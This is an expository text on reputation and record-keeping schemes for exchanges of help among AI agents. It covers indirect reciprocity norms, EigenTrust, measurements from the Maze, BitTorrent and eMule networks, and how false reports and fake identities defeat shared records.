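EigenTrust can also underrate honest agents that mostly deal with one another. When Lian, Peng and colleagues applied it to Maze's logs, users on college networks ranked low. These users downloaded much more from outside their networks than they uploaded, so they received little trust from outside, however much they helped each other. Two users who had each uploaded more than 300 gigabytes, mostly to others on their own network, ranked level with an outsider who had uploaded less than 10. Agents that share a narrow specialism could be underrated in the same way.

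### Labels and the rules for assigning them

Points and EigenTrust scores both depend on the help an agent has given, but neither depends on whether it had a good reason to refuse a request. Theorists of indirect reciprocity have studied this problem using a simpler record, in which each agent is labelled either good or bad. They call the rule for assigning these labels a social norm. The table shows the label a helper receives under four common norms. The last column gives the level of cooperation that *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) reports for a model where everyone sees the same labels.

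| Norm | Helps a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a good agent | Refuses a bad agent | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | good | bad | bad | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | good | good | bad | good | 0.75 |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | 0.24 |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | 0.96 |

The model has 100 agents, and the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up. Each agent always helps, never helps, or helps only those with a good label, and agents tend to copy whoever earns more.

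Image scoring labels an agent by whether it helped, regardless of the recipient's label. Suppose the data broker has taken help from many agents and given none, so its label is bad, and it now asks the laboratory for a code review. With the usual b = 7 and c = 1, the laboratory saves 1 by refusing. But the refusal turns its own label bad, and the law firm's agent then rejects its next request for a search, which would have been worth 7. The laboratory therefore does better by helping, and the broker gets its review despite its bad label. If the laboratory refuses on principle, the law firm faces the same choice when the laboratory asks for the search, so one justified refusal can spread bad labels through a chain of honest agents.

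Simple standing fixes this by treating the refusal to help a bad agent as good conduct. The laboratory can turn the broker away, save 1 and keep its label. The broker then gets no more help until it has helped someone. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) explains that standing and stern judging, unlike image scoring, give a helper a reason to consider the other party's reputation.

Shunning does worst because an agent that receives a request from a bad agent is labelled bad whether it helps or refuses. Stern judging does best, probably because it also penalises helping free-riders. Under simple standing, agents that help everyone keep their good labels, so they can become common and free-riders can then exploit them. The drawback of stern judging is that agents are labelled bad even if they help a free-rider out of kindness or without checking its label.

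More complex norms also consider the helper's own label. They must judge eight situations, since the helper can be good or bad, the other party can be good or bad, and the helper can help or refuse. An agent also needs a rule for whether to help under each of the four pairs of labels. These 12 yes-or-no choices allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* reports that only eight of them sustain cooperation and resist both free-riders and other rare strategies. Average payoffs under these eight are close to the maximum, b − c, even with occasional errors and a benefit b only slightly above the cost c.

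Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified these norms, which theorists call the leading eight. They include simple standing and stern judging but not image scoring or shunning. Under all eight, helping a good agent is good, refusing a good agent is bad, and a good agent that refuses a bad one stays good. The norms differ in how they judge an agent that helps a bad one, and in how they judge a bad agent that refuses another bad one.

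*Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (Zhang and van der Schaar, 2011) proposes a numerical version of the same idea, in which a trusted server keeps a score from 0 to L for each user. The designer sets a rule for whom each user must serve, given both parties' scores. After each period, the server rewards users who followed the rule for every request they received, and a single breach counts against them. A user reaches the top score by cooperating for L periods in a row. Refusing to serve a low-scoring user doesn't hurt the refuser's score if the rule calls for refusal.

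All of these norms require a record of refusals. Maze's log and EigenTrust's ratings cover only exchanges that took place, so they would not show that an agent declines every request. Judging a refusal also requires knowing the requester's label at the time. Agents would have to log requests as well as completed work, and the norm would need some allowance for an agent that declines because it is busy.

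### When agents disagree about who is good

The results in the table assume that everyone agrees on each agent's label, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) calls a strong idealisation. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) drops this assumption. In its model, each agent keeps its own list of labels, updates it from the exchanges it happens to observe, and sometimes mistakes help for refusal or refusal for help.

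Suppose the law firm's agent misreads one exchange and wrongly labels the software firm bad. When the software firm next asks for a search, the law firm refuses, which is correct according to its own list. The laboratory sees a good agent turned away, so it labels the law firm bad and refuses its next request. That refusal looks justified to everyone except the law firm, which now labels the laboratory bad, so one misreading has led to disagreements about the reputations of all three.

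How far such errors spread depends on the norm. Under stern judging, an observer that is wrong about the recipient will also be wrong about the helper, whether the helper helps or refuses. Under simple standing, this happens only when the helper refuses, because helping is always good. Under image scoring it never happens, because the observer ignores the recipient's label when judging the helper.

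*Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) reprints the simulation study with its full settings. Each population had 30 agents that followed a norm, 30 that always helped and 30 free-riders. Agents observed 90 per cent of exchanges and misread 5 per cent of those. The next table gives the share of each group that the norm's followers considered good over the second million exchanges. The last column comes from a separate simulation, in which 50 agents could switch between following the norm, always helping and never helping, and the benefit of help was five times its cost.

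| Norm | Fellow followers | Agents that always help | Free-riders | Time the norm prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 90% | 96% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Stern judging | 50% | 51% | 50% | 0.0% |
| Staying | 86% | 95% | 5% | 24.4% |
| Consistent standing | 57% | 63% | 10% | 89.1% |

Stern judging, the best of the four norms when labels are public, is no better than a coin toss when they are private. Pires and colleagues found the same reversal in their model, where a norm close to stern judging produced the most cooperation with public labels and almost none with private ones. A norm close to image scoring was only moderately successful, but private labels hurt it much less.

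The problem with simple standing is that a free-rider can earn a good label by refusing another free-rider, because the norm treats an agent that refuses only free-riders the same as one that refuses everyone. This becomes easier as the number of free-riders grows. The other two norms, both among the leading eight, prevent it by taking the refuser's own label into account. Under staying, an agent keeps its current label when it deals with a bad agent. Under consistent standing, a good agent must refuse a bad one, but a bad agent that meets another bad one must help it to regain a good label for itself.

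Hilbe and colleagues found that average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent even under consistent standing, so much of the gain from helping goes unrealised. A population that follows this norm always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that further errors build up in the meantime. Under some of the other norms, including stern judging and staying, one disagreement can permanently split the population into two groups that each consider the other bad.

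### Restoring agreement

Occasional forgiveness works well in direct reciprocity, but it did little to restore cooperation under the leading eight when Schmid tested two versions of it. In the first, observers sometimes gave a good label where the norm called for a bad one. This reduced cooperation further, because each observer forgave at different moments, which created new disagreements. In the second, agents sometimes helped those they considered bad, which at best raised cooperation slightly.

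Sharing verdicts works better. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) lists rapid gossip and a central institution that broadcasts reputations as two ways to reach consensus. A central institution suits agents well because thousands of them can read the same database. That database should store final verdicts, because agents that share only the events and apply their own norms can still disagree. For example, the language models that Pires and colleagues tested differed in how they judged help for bad agents.

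In the models with public labels, one observer's mistake reaches everyone, but cooperation survives because all agents respond to it in the same way. The exception is an agent wrongly labelled bad, which everyone refuses to help until it restores its label. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, modelled groups that contribute to a common pool. Reducing undeserved bad labels allowed many more norms to reach the highest level of cooperation, while reducing undeserved good labels only added norms that sustained little cooperation. If the same holds for favours between two agents, whoever keeps the record should work hardest at avoiding undeserved bad labels.

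If agents must rely on their own observations, finer scores help. Schmid replaced the two labels with a number that rises or falls with each observed action, and an agent counts as good while its number is above a threshold. A single misreading then seldom changes anyone's view. With this scoring, four of the leading eight achieved high cooperation even with considerable noise. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* points out that real reputation systems already use graded opinions.

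Schmid's other remedy, generous scoring, is simpler. An agent judges another only by its last action, always giving a good label for helping and sometimes for refusing. Because no judgment depends on an earlier one, disagreements cannot spread. Schmid proved that generous scoring is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by being the only one to abandon it. This makes it attractive for agents that cannot agree on a central judge, although it will sometimes reward a free-rider or punish a justified refusal.

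### Who stores the record and who can read it

Maze kept its record on a central server. After each transfer, both parties sent a report, and the server adjusted their points. Each log entry contained both users' identities, the times of the transfer, the number of bytes, the downloader's network address and the file's full path, so the server's operator could see who had taken what from whom. Over about a month in 2005, the log covered 161,000 users and more than 32 million transfers. A similar log for agents could show which questions a law firm had researched and when, which might expose a client's case. Other agents need only the firm's point total, so the operator can publish that and keep the log secret, but the firm must still trust the operator.

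EigenTrust can run without a central keeper. A mathematical function assigns each agent several other agents as score managers. They collect ratings from everyone the agent has helped and compute its score. Anyone who wants the score asks all of them and accepts the majority answer, so a single dishonest manager cannot change the result. Kamvar and colleagues intended managers not to know whose scores they were computing. However, a manager learns which agents have dealt with the one it manages, and in a small market that list could reveal the agent's identity.

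The schemes also differ in who may add to the record. In EigenTrust, only an agent that has received help can rate the helper. The ERC-8004 registry is far more open. A system of labels must also accept reports of refusals, usually from the agent that was refused, and these reports reveal what that agent wanted and could not get.

Keeping the record takes work, but the computation is manageable. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, EigenTrust's scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. Maze's server took about two hours to compute its users' EigenTrust scores and two more personal rankings. Judging conduct may take more work, especially if somebody has to decide whether a refusal was justified. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) proposes that members pay for this judging through a tax, which they may accept because reliable public judgements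 increase cooperation.

Queries can also give information away. If the laboratory's agent asks for the software firm's score, whoever answers learns that the two may be about to do business. Maze's developers built a system that avoids this. Its server signs each user's rankings and sends them at the start of a session, so the user can look up any score on their own computer, though the scores may be a few hours old.

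## Checking whether partners meet often enough

Bilateral ledgers take less work and reveal less than a shared record, so agents are better off with them wherever they are enough to sustain help. Whether they are enough depends on how often the same two agents meet and on how the benefit of help, b, compares with what the helper gives up, c.

### Nowak's two conditions

Nowak derives one condition for each kind of reciprocity. For direct reciprocity, he compares agents that never help with agents that play tit-for-tat, starting with help. Both agents can help at every meeting. Let w be the probability that the same two meet again. Two tit-for-tat players then have 1/(1 − w) meetings on average, and each earns b − c at every one. An agent that never helps earns b from a tit-for-tat player at their first meeting and nothing afterwards. It does worse than the tit-for-tat players around it if

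(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, or w > c/b

For indirect reciprocity, let q be the probability that an agent knows the record of whoever it meets. Agents help unless they know that the other is a free-rider. A free-rider then gets help only from those who don't know its record, which is worth b(1 − q) per meeting on average, while the others earn b − c. Free-riding does not pay if

b − c > b(1 − q), or q > c/b

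With b = 7 and c = 1, both thresholds are 1/7, or about 14 per cent. With b = 3, they are about 33 per cent.

These conditions apply when nearly everyone already reciprocates. Nowak adds that a population of free-riders can always resist a few tit-for-tat players. His payoffs imply that the two types earn the same when the share of tit-for-tat players is c(1 − w)/((b − c)w). With b = 7 and c = 1, that share is one in six if w is 50 per cent, but two in three if w is 20 per cent. The same shares hold for indirect reciprocity, with q in place of w. A new market where partners seldom meet again may therefore need a majority of reciprocating agents from the start, even though w is above the threshold.

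### When partners change

In a market, w depends on how many agents there are and how long they stay. As a simple example, suppose N agents pair up at random each round and both agents in a pair can help. After each round, another round follows with probability d. An agent never again helps a partner that has refused it.

If the agents keep bilateral ledgers, one that refuses its partner today saves c. It loses the exchange of favours at all their later meetings, each worth b − c. It can expect d/(1 − d) more rounds, and it will meet this partner in one out of every N − 1 of them. Refusing does not pay if

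c ≤ (b − c)/(N − 1) × d/(1 − d)

or, rearranged,

N − 1 ≤ (b − c)d / (c(1 − d))

With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, an agent can expect nine more rounds and the right-hand side is 18, so ledgers can sustain help among up to 19 agents. This agrees with Nowak's condition, because among 19 agents the probability that two partners meet again before the rounds end is one in three, which equals c/b.

Now suppose that the agents share a record, and that each later partner sees a past refusal with probability q. An agent that refuses once and then goes back to helping loses b − c in a share q of its later rounds. A single refusal does not pay if

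q ≥ c(1 − d) / ((b − c)d)

With the same numbers, q must be at least 5.6 per cent, or 1 in 18. The number of possible partners, 18, appears again because a bilateral ledger works like a shared record that only one of them can read.

However, 5.6 per cent is too low a target for a designer. If the record never clears, an agent with one refusal on it gains nothing by helping again, so it will refuse everyone from then on. It saves c in every round and loses b in a fraction q of later rounds. To deter this, q must be at least c/(bd), which is 37 per cent here, slightly above Nowak's 33 per cent. The limit of 19 agents for ledgers stays the same, because an agent that has cheated one partner is still in good standing with the others and has reason to help them.

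| b (with c = 1) | d | Expected further rounds | Most agents with ledgers | q to deter one refusal | q to deter permanent refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 5.6% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 99 | 199 | 0.5% | 34% |
| 7 | 0.9 | 9 | 55 | 1.9% | 16% |
| 7 | 0.99 | 99 | 595 | 0.2% | 14% |

If agents stay about ten times as long, ledgers can support about ten times as many of them, but the q required for a shared record hardly changes. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the game theory, gives the same limit in general form: punishment between pairs works if (1 − d)N is small.

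The calculation assumes that all favours have the same b and c, that no agent refuses by mistake or returns under a new name, and that the shared record is accurate. It also assumes that both agents can help at every meeting. If only one of them can, chosen at random each time, a later meeting is worth half as much and the limit falls from 19 agents to 10.

A further assumption is that help is worth the same whether or not the receiver also helps. That fails when two agents' contributions are useful only together. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025) proved in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* that full cooperation can still be an equilibrium in such cases, under direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity or a mixture. But their proof relies on strategies under which an agent earns the same whether or not it deviates, so its owner has no reason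 to prefer complying to deviating.

The least realistic assumption is that agents are paired at random. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes direct reciprocity as problematic in medium-sized or large populations that are well connected, but many large markets are not well connected. If an agent in a market of 10,000 spreads its exchanges over 12 partners, the relevant N is 13, counting the agent itself.

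### A triangle of one-way needs

Even a very small N does not help if needs run in one direction. In the three-agent ring from the introduction, A needs help from B, B from C, and C from A. Three agents are far below the limit of 55 for b = 7 and d = 0.9, but A can never repay B directly. Nowak's w is therefore zero for every pair, and private history fails although all three are willing to help. Feldman and colleagues call this one-way pattern of need asymmetry of interest.

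A milder form occurs even when needs balance in the long run. If A happens to ask B for help twice before B asks A for anything, B's ledger shows that A has received help and given none. Chance produces many such imbalances when partners change every round.

### Feldman and colleagues' simulation

Feldman and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network to find out how far private history can go. In each round, every player makes one request to a randomly chosen other and receives one on average. The payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 7 and c = 1. The player that asks, the client, cannot tell which player, or server, ignored its request. (On a real network, a user can simply not answer a search.)

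A third of the players always help, a third never do and a third follow a rule the researchers call Reciprocative. A player's generosity is the help it has given divided by the help it has taken. A Reciprocative player divides the requester's generosity by its own and helps with that probability. Dividing by its own generosity prevents two honest players from refusing each other merely because both have taken more than they have given. The rule counts only help, because refusals leave no record.

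After each round, each player has a 5 per cent chance of learning, which means it adopts the strategy that has scored best among its own results and those of the players it has dealt with. Each player also has a 0.01 per cent chance of leaving each round, and a newcomer with the same strategy replaces any player that leaves. A run lasts 1,000 rounds.

With private history and 60 players, the average score settled at 3.7 out of a possible 6. All the free-riders had disappeared by then, and the other 2.3 points were lost because honest players refused each other over temporary imbalances. With 120 players, the score fell to 0.5, so cooperation had almost vanished. *Incentives for Cooperation in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Lai, Feldman and colleagues, 2003) had already reported that private history fails as the population grows.

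The researchers then let players choose whom to ask. Each player kept a list of those that had helped it and a list of those it had helped, and was equally likely to pick its next server from either. The second list matters because helpers soon refuse a player that keeps asking without repaying them, whereas those it has helped get a chance to reciprocate when it asks them. To stop the population from splitting into tiny groups, the researchers also assumed that a server could fulfil only 30 per cent of requests. With these lists, private history sustained cooperation in large populations too.

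Relying on a list of known partners worked only at low turnover, since the list is useless once those partners have left. With shared history, cooperation reached its maximum whatever the size of the population, and it survived until about 10 per cent of players left in every round, which means an average stay of ten rounds.

The earlier formulas help explain the difference. A bilateral ledger keeps its value only while both partners stay. If each has a 90 per cent chance of staying each round, the chance that both stay is 81 per cent, and with b = 7 the limit is 26 agents. A shared record keeps its value as long as its subject stays, because newcomers can read it too. Every record in these runs was true. When free-riders filed false reports, shared history failed at every population size unless players weighed each report by its source.

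### Why learning agents give up too soon

The formula does not predict the collapse at 120 players. At a turnover of 0.01 per cent, ledgers should work for tens of thousands of agents. Even within the 1,000 rounds of a run, each of the 120 players can expect more than eight requests from every other player. By the formula, one later exchange for every six partners would be enough to make refusing unprofitable.

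But the formula describes an agent that looks far ahead and knows that everyone else will reciprocate, whereas the simulated players go by what each strategy has earned so far. Free-riding earns more at first, because a Reciprocative player refuses a free-rider only after helping it once. Among 120 players, a client asks any particular server only once in 119 rounds on average, while players have a chance to learn roughly once every 20 rounds.

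A rough calculation shows how long this early advantage lasts. Compared with a player that always helps, a free-rider saves about 1 a round and loses 7 whenever a server turns it away, so it stays ahead until one request in seven fails. Only a third of the servers are Reciprocative, so 43 per cent of those must already have helped it once. That takes about 33 rounds with 60 players and 66 with 120. Meanwhile, other players copy the free-riders, which leaves fewer Reciprocative players and delays the turning point. Mistaken refusals between honest players, which the calculation leaves out, delay it further.

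Owners of AI agents can make the same mistake. If they adjust an agent's settings every week based on that week's results, but partners typically return once a quarter, refusing to help will look profitable every time they check. They should judge a setting over a period several times longer than the usual gap between meetings with the same partner.

Shared observation removes most of this delay. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* simulated ten players that never met the same partner twice but could watch all of one another's exchanges. Four of them used these observations to estimate how selfish or altruistic each of the others was, by the same method they used to learn from their own exchanges. Their estimates moved towards the truth after only a few observations.

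### How often partners met on real networks

Measurements from two file-sharing networks suggest that repeat meetings can be very rare. In *One hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues followed 55,523 BitTorrent swarms in August 2007. A swarm is the group of clients that exchange pieces of one file or set of files. Of the pairs of users who met, 91.5 per cent met in only one swarm that month.

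Even this figure probably overstates how often users met again. The researchers knew when a user had been in a swarm but not when the user left, and the 91.5 per cent assumes that nobody left. When they assumed instead that each user stayed for eight hours, fewer than 1 per cent of pairs met again. On the other hand, the researchers told users apart partly by network address, so they may have counted someone whose address changed as a new person.

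Repeat meetings matter for a lasting ledger like eMule's, but not for BitTorrent's tit-for-tat. Another study had found a median download speed of 10 kilobits per second on eDonkey, the network that eMule uses. Piatek and colleagues suspect that a lack of repeat meetings also explains these slow downloads, but they did not measure repeat meetings there.

Lian and colleagues measured coverage more directly in Maze. They found that about 2 per cent of a user's uploads went to people from whom that user had downloaded in the past month. They call the other 98 per cent blind uploads, because the uploader had no opinion of the recipient. When they replayed a month of traffic in the most popular files, the share of uploads that were not blind stayed at around 3 per cent for most of the month. On an average day, a user downloaded from about 36 of Maze's 1.4 million users, so a free-rider could get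 plenty of files while cheating each user only once.

If q is 2 per cent, Nowak's condition requires help to be worth more than 50 times what it takes to give. A quick answer from an agent that already has it may meet that condition, but a code review is unlikely to.

The BitTorrent figure weights every pair equally, while the Maze figure gives more weight to pairs that exchange more data. Suppose the laboratory's agent receives 900 requests from one regular partner and one request each from 100 strangers. Only 1 per cent of its pairs meet again, but about 90 per cent of its requests come from an agent it knows. A ledger would work well there, although someone who counted only pairs would conclude the opposite.

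### Contagious punishment among strangers

Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that, in theory, agents can sustain help without meeting the same partner again and without any shared record, even if each knows only its own experience. Each agent helps everyone until somebody refuses it, and from then on it refuses everyone. A single refusal therefore spreads through the population and eventually comes back to the agent that started it.

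This could even keep the triangle going without any of the three needing to know what happened between the other two. If A refuses to help C, C stops helping B in the next round, and B stops helping A in the round after that. A saves 1 in each of the first two rounds, then loses 6 in every later round.

Refusal also spreads quickly. When agents pair up at random, the number refusing roughly doubles each round at first. Among 120 agents, about two thirds would be refusing seven rounds after the first refusal, and nearly all after nine. With 1,200 agents, this takes only about three more rounds. By contrast, an agent among 120 waits an average of 119 rounds to meet a particular partner again. Contagion can therefore deter cheating in populations much too large for bilateral ledgers.

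But an agent that is refused help may not want to refuse others in turn. If it believes that nearly everyone else is still helping, it may earn more by continuing to help, which slows the spread of refusals. Wolitzky describes how the economist Glenn Ellison solved this problem in 1994 by making the punishment milder. In one version, a random signal that everyone can see occasionally restarts cooperation. Cooperation under Ellison's scheme also survives mistakes if they are rare enough. As the population grows, however, the same rate of mistakes per agent starts more waves of refusal.

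Permanent free-riders do more damage than occasional mistakes. If each of 120 agents has a 1 per cent chance of being one, there is a 70 per cent chance of at least one in the group. Under the simplest form of contagion, a single permanent free-rider would soon end all help. Wolitzky reports a proof that no cleverer strategy avoids this in a large population where agents cannot recognise one another. Average payoffs fall almost to what they would be if nobody helped, however small the chance that any given agent is a permanent free-rider. This happens because nobody knows exactly how many free-riders there are, so one more makes hardly any visible difference, and an ordinary agent can stop helping without provoking much of a response.

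Recognising partners helps only if the same agents meet often enough to rely on bilateral punishment. If (1 − d)N is large, the same negative result holds, even when each agent also sees the latest action of a few others chosen at random. An agent learns about one partner per round, so it needs on the order of N rounds to keep track of everyone, and by then a punishment comes too late to matter. Wolitzky's remedy is gossip, in which partners tell each other what they think of every other agent. This spreads information fast enough to restore cooperation under much weaker conditions. The obvious way for software agents to gossip is to share their records.

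Contagion remains wasteful even when agents know more about each other. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) models partners who see each other's past successes and failures. An exchange can succeed only if both sides help, and even then it sometimes fails. After a failure, an agent starts refusing permanently only some of the time, which makes the scheme more tolerant of bad luck. With b = 7 and c = 1, the paper's formula implies that both sides help in at most 95 per cent of meetings if exchanges in which both help succeed 90 per cent of the time. The maximum falls to 69 per cent if such exchanges succeed 60 per cent of the time, and cooperation is impossible if they succeed less than about 49 per cent of the time.

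Fudenberg and Wolitzky also compared community enforcement with fixed partnerships. As failures become more common or cheating more tempting, the community loses more than the partnerships do, because its punishments spread to innocent agents. They conclude that community enforcement is best suited to small favours. An agent might therefore answer brief questions for anyone in good standing, but keep long jobs whose quality is hard to judge for regular partners.

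### Measuring coverage in agent logs

File-sharing figures are a reason for caution, but they are not enough to make the choice for agents that do other kinds of work. An operator can measure coverage from a log of requests. Each entry should contain the time, the requester, the helper, the kind of help, its approximate burden and whether the helper agreed. The log must include refused requests, because omitting them would overstate coverage wherever agents turn strangers away. Copies of an agent that share an owner and a record should appear under one name.

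The operator then goes through the requests in chronological order and checks what the helper could have known at the time of each one. The next table shows this check for eight granted requests.

| Request | Has the helper dealt with the requester? | Has the requester helped this helper? | Has anyone dealt with the requester? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software firm asks laboratory | no | no | no |
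| 2. Laboratory asks law firm | no | no | yes |
| 3. Law firm asks software firm | no | no | yes |
| 4. Software firm asks laboratory | yes | no | yes |
| 5. Data broker asks laboratory | no | no | no |
| 6. Laboratory asks software firm | yes | yes | yes |
| 7. Software firm asks laboratory | yes | yes | yes |
| 8. Data broker asks law firm | no | no | yes |
| Share answering yes | 38% | 25% | 75% |

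Private history covers 38 per cent of these requests and shared history 75 per cent. The middle column is stricter because it counts only requesters that have earned credit with the helper. A large gap between the first two columns means much of the help goes one way. In request 4, for instance, the laboratory's own history shows only that the software firm has taken its help, while a shared record would show that the firm has since helped the law firm.

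A real log needs an initial period that builds up records but does not count towards the result. Otherwise, early requests seem to come from strangers only because the log has just begun. The operator should repeat the calculation with histories of different lengths, such as 30, 90 and 180 days, and focus on the length that matches how long credit would last in the planned ledger. Weighting requests by their burden, as Lian and colleagues did with megabytes, is also useful because an agent may know the source of most of its small requests and still do its largest jobs for strangers.

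Coverage looks backwards, but the incentive to help depends on future exchanges. For a bilateral ledger, the operator should therefore also count what happens after each exchange. Let R be the average number of times that the partner later helps this agent, and G the average number of times that this agent later helps the partner. An agent that refuses now saves the present favour and G later ones, but loses R favours in return. A ledger gives it enough reason to help if

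bR ≥ c(1 + G)

With b = 7 and c = 1, values of R = 0.4 and G = 0.5 pass the test, since 2.8 is more than 1.5. Values of R = 0.1 and G = 0.2 fail, since 0.7 is less than 1.2. The operator does not need to estimate N and d separately, because how often partners return already reflects both. To give every exchange the same time for a return, the operator can take the exchanges from the first half of the log and follow each for a fixed period, such as 90 days. If the operator cannot tell whether a partner has left, they can calculate an upper and a lower figure, as Piatek and colleagues did.

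The operator compares a shared record's coverage with c/(bd), or roughly c/b if agents stay for a long time. Coverage should include only records that a helper could have consulted before deciding, which excludes a report that arrives a day late when the helper must answer within a second.

Both tests need estimates of b and c, which are hard to obtain. The operator can estimate b from the price of the same service elsewhere and c from the helper's spending on models and computing, then repeat the tests with b half as large. The operator should also test each kind of agent separately, because code reviewers that trade with one another may pass while legal-search agents in the same market fail.

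The log records how agents behave under present rules, but a ledger would give them a reason to return to partners they know. The operator can estimate this effect by replaying the log and sending each request to a known partner whenever one offers the same service and has time. If coverage rises enough in the replay, a directory that lists known partners first may be enough. If it stays low, most helpers will keep meeting strangers and will need information from others.

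## Keeping false reports and fake identities out of a shared record

Reports from other agents can be false. Suppose the data broker's agent asks the laboratory's agent for a code review, and ten other agents report that the broker has helped them. If the laboratory keeps a bilateral ledger, it credits only help it has received itself, so the ten reports make no difference. Even if the broker runs all ten agents, the laboratory doesn't need to find out. A global reputation is meant to cover agents the laboratory doesn't know, so it has to draw on reports from other agents the laboratory doesn't know either.

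Fake identities can still exploit a helper that keeps a ledger, but each can take only what the helper gives to strangers. Cheating one helper also does not improve the cheat's standing with the next, whereas a falsely inflated global score improves it with every helper that consults the score.

### What a false report gains

| False report | Example | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Invented help | The broker's second identity reports a search that never took place | Strangers help the broker, and each favour is worth 7 |
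| Staged help | Two agents swap work that neither of them needs | The same, and the log shows a real exchange |
| False accusation | The broker reports that the software firm did bad work | The firm falls behind the broker in other agents' queues |
| Invented excuse | The laboratory refuses an honest agent and reports it as a free-rider | The laboratory saves 1 and keeps its good label |
| Withheld credit | The law firm does not report help it has received | In a points system, the firm keeps its points |

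How much a reporter loses by making a false report depends on the scoring rule. In a balanced points system, praise uses up the reporter's own points. Colluders can move points among themselves but cannot create any, apart from the opening balances of new identities. Ratings usually take nothing from the rater. An agent that competes for a high rank also has a motive to rate others falsely. Loiseau (2016) states in the lectures *Network Economics* that no scoring rule can remove this motive if it treats all agents alike and never lowers an agent's rank for an extra good rating.

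### Collusion in Maze

Maze's generous points rule made staged help profitable. If two users sent each other a 1,000-megabyte file, each earned 1,500 points and spent 490, for a net gain of 1,010 points, even if the files were useless.

Lian and colleagues searched a month of Maze's logs for signs of this. The simplest sign was repeated uploads of the same data. On 148 of about 4.5 million links from an uploader to a downloader, total traffic was more than ten times the amount of distinct data. One user, whom the researchers call Alice, uploaded the same 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times.

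Another sign was a pair of users who dealt mostly with each other. Of the 28,000 pairs who had uploaded in both directions, 73 sent more to each other than to everyone else. One user in these pairs, Harry, uploaded 27 gigabytes to his partner, downloaded 81 from her and uploaded nothing to anybody else, yet came out ahead in points. Two friends with the same tastes could produce a similar pattern, and the researchers stress that they could observe only behaviour, not intent. Most of the suspicious pairs had similar network addresses, which suggests fast local connections that made large, pointless transfers practical.

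Some users did this without a partner by registering extra accounts, which the researchers call spam accounts, and using them to download from their main account. A new account started with enough points to download seven 1,000-megabyte files before its balance fell close to the level at which Maze slowed it down, and these downloads earned the main account 10,500 points. The owner then abandoned the spam account, usually after a day or two. Users could also have kept their downloads fast by moving to a new account, but they would have lost their main account's status and list of friends.

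These users could be detected because they had many accounts but few computers. Honest users who uploaded about a terabyte sent roughly 1 per cent of it to any one machine, while seven users who uploaded more than 50 gigabytes sent over 60 per cent to a single machine. Other tests had already caught six of the seven, but the researchers' tests for pairs and for spam accounts had both missed the seventh. This measure would work less well for AI agents, since one cloud server can run thousands of honest agents and a cheat can cheaply rent space on many servers. An investigator would have to look for something else that a cheat's identities share, such as a source of money.

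### How EigenTrust misjudged the same users

EigenTrust gives more weight to reports from agents with high scores, which should make praise from spam accounts worthless. Lian and colleagues tested this on the Maze logs, using the amount one user had downloaded from another as the first user's rating of the second. They chose ten well-known users as pre-trusted and returned 10% of the total score to those ten in each round (a = 0.1).

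One colluder, Larry, uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, 29 of them to his colluding partners. His score would have been 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ without his uploads to reputable users. Lian and colleagues report that 200 megabytes of such uploads raised it about a hundredfold, to 8.2 × 10⁻⁶. Another 734 kilobytes, uploaded to a pre-trusted user, Ted, raised it to 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ and moved Larry from 1,905th place to 334th.

EigenTrust's formula explains why such a small favour raised Larry's score so much. Ted uploaded 3.8 terabytes that month but downloaded only 124 megabytes, so Larry's 734 kilobytes were 0.59 per cent of all the help Ted had received. As one of ten pre-trusted users, Ted held at least 0.01 of the total score. He therefore passed at least 0.9 × 0.0059 × 0.01, or 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, to Larry, which accounts for almost all of the increase. An agent that gives a lot and rarely needs help will always pass a large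 share of its trust to the few that help it. A dishonest AI agent could exploit this by offering a leading agent one free search.

Heavy uploaders on college networks received low scores, which was the opposite mistake. Users at one university exchanged 15 terabytes with each other and downloaded 5.6 terabytes from outside, but uploaded only 172 gigabytes to outsiders. Under the formula, this pattern resembled collusion. One of these users, Wayne, had served 722 users on 614 machines, yet his score fell into a group about a thousand times lower than that of other users with similar uploads. Jane, who used spam accounts, was in the higher group. About 5 per cent of Maze's users belonged to clusters like the one at this university.

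### Why equal treatment leaves an opening

Larry benefited because EigenTrust gives some users a special status. A designer might therefore prefer a symmetric rule, which treats everyone alike. Under such a rule, swapping two agents' names throughout the record swaps their scores and changes nothing else. The average rating and PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, which EigenTrust resembles, are both symmetric.

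Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rule can guarantee that an agent never improves its rank with fake identities. The proof works by copying the whole network. In the earlier EigenTrust example, the data broker came last of four agents. Suppose the broker registers four fake identities, one for each agent, and has them give each other the same ratings that the real agents gave. The record now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric rule must give the fake laboratory the same score as the real one. The broker can then ask for help as the fake laboratory, moving from last place to a tie for first.

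An attack can succeed without copying everything. Loiseau gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule is safe in every network even if the attacker can add just one identity. The theorem does not establish how much an attack would require or gain in a particular market, so a symmetric rule may be good enough where identities are expensive and favours are small.

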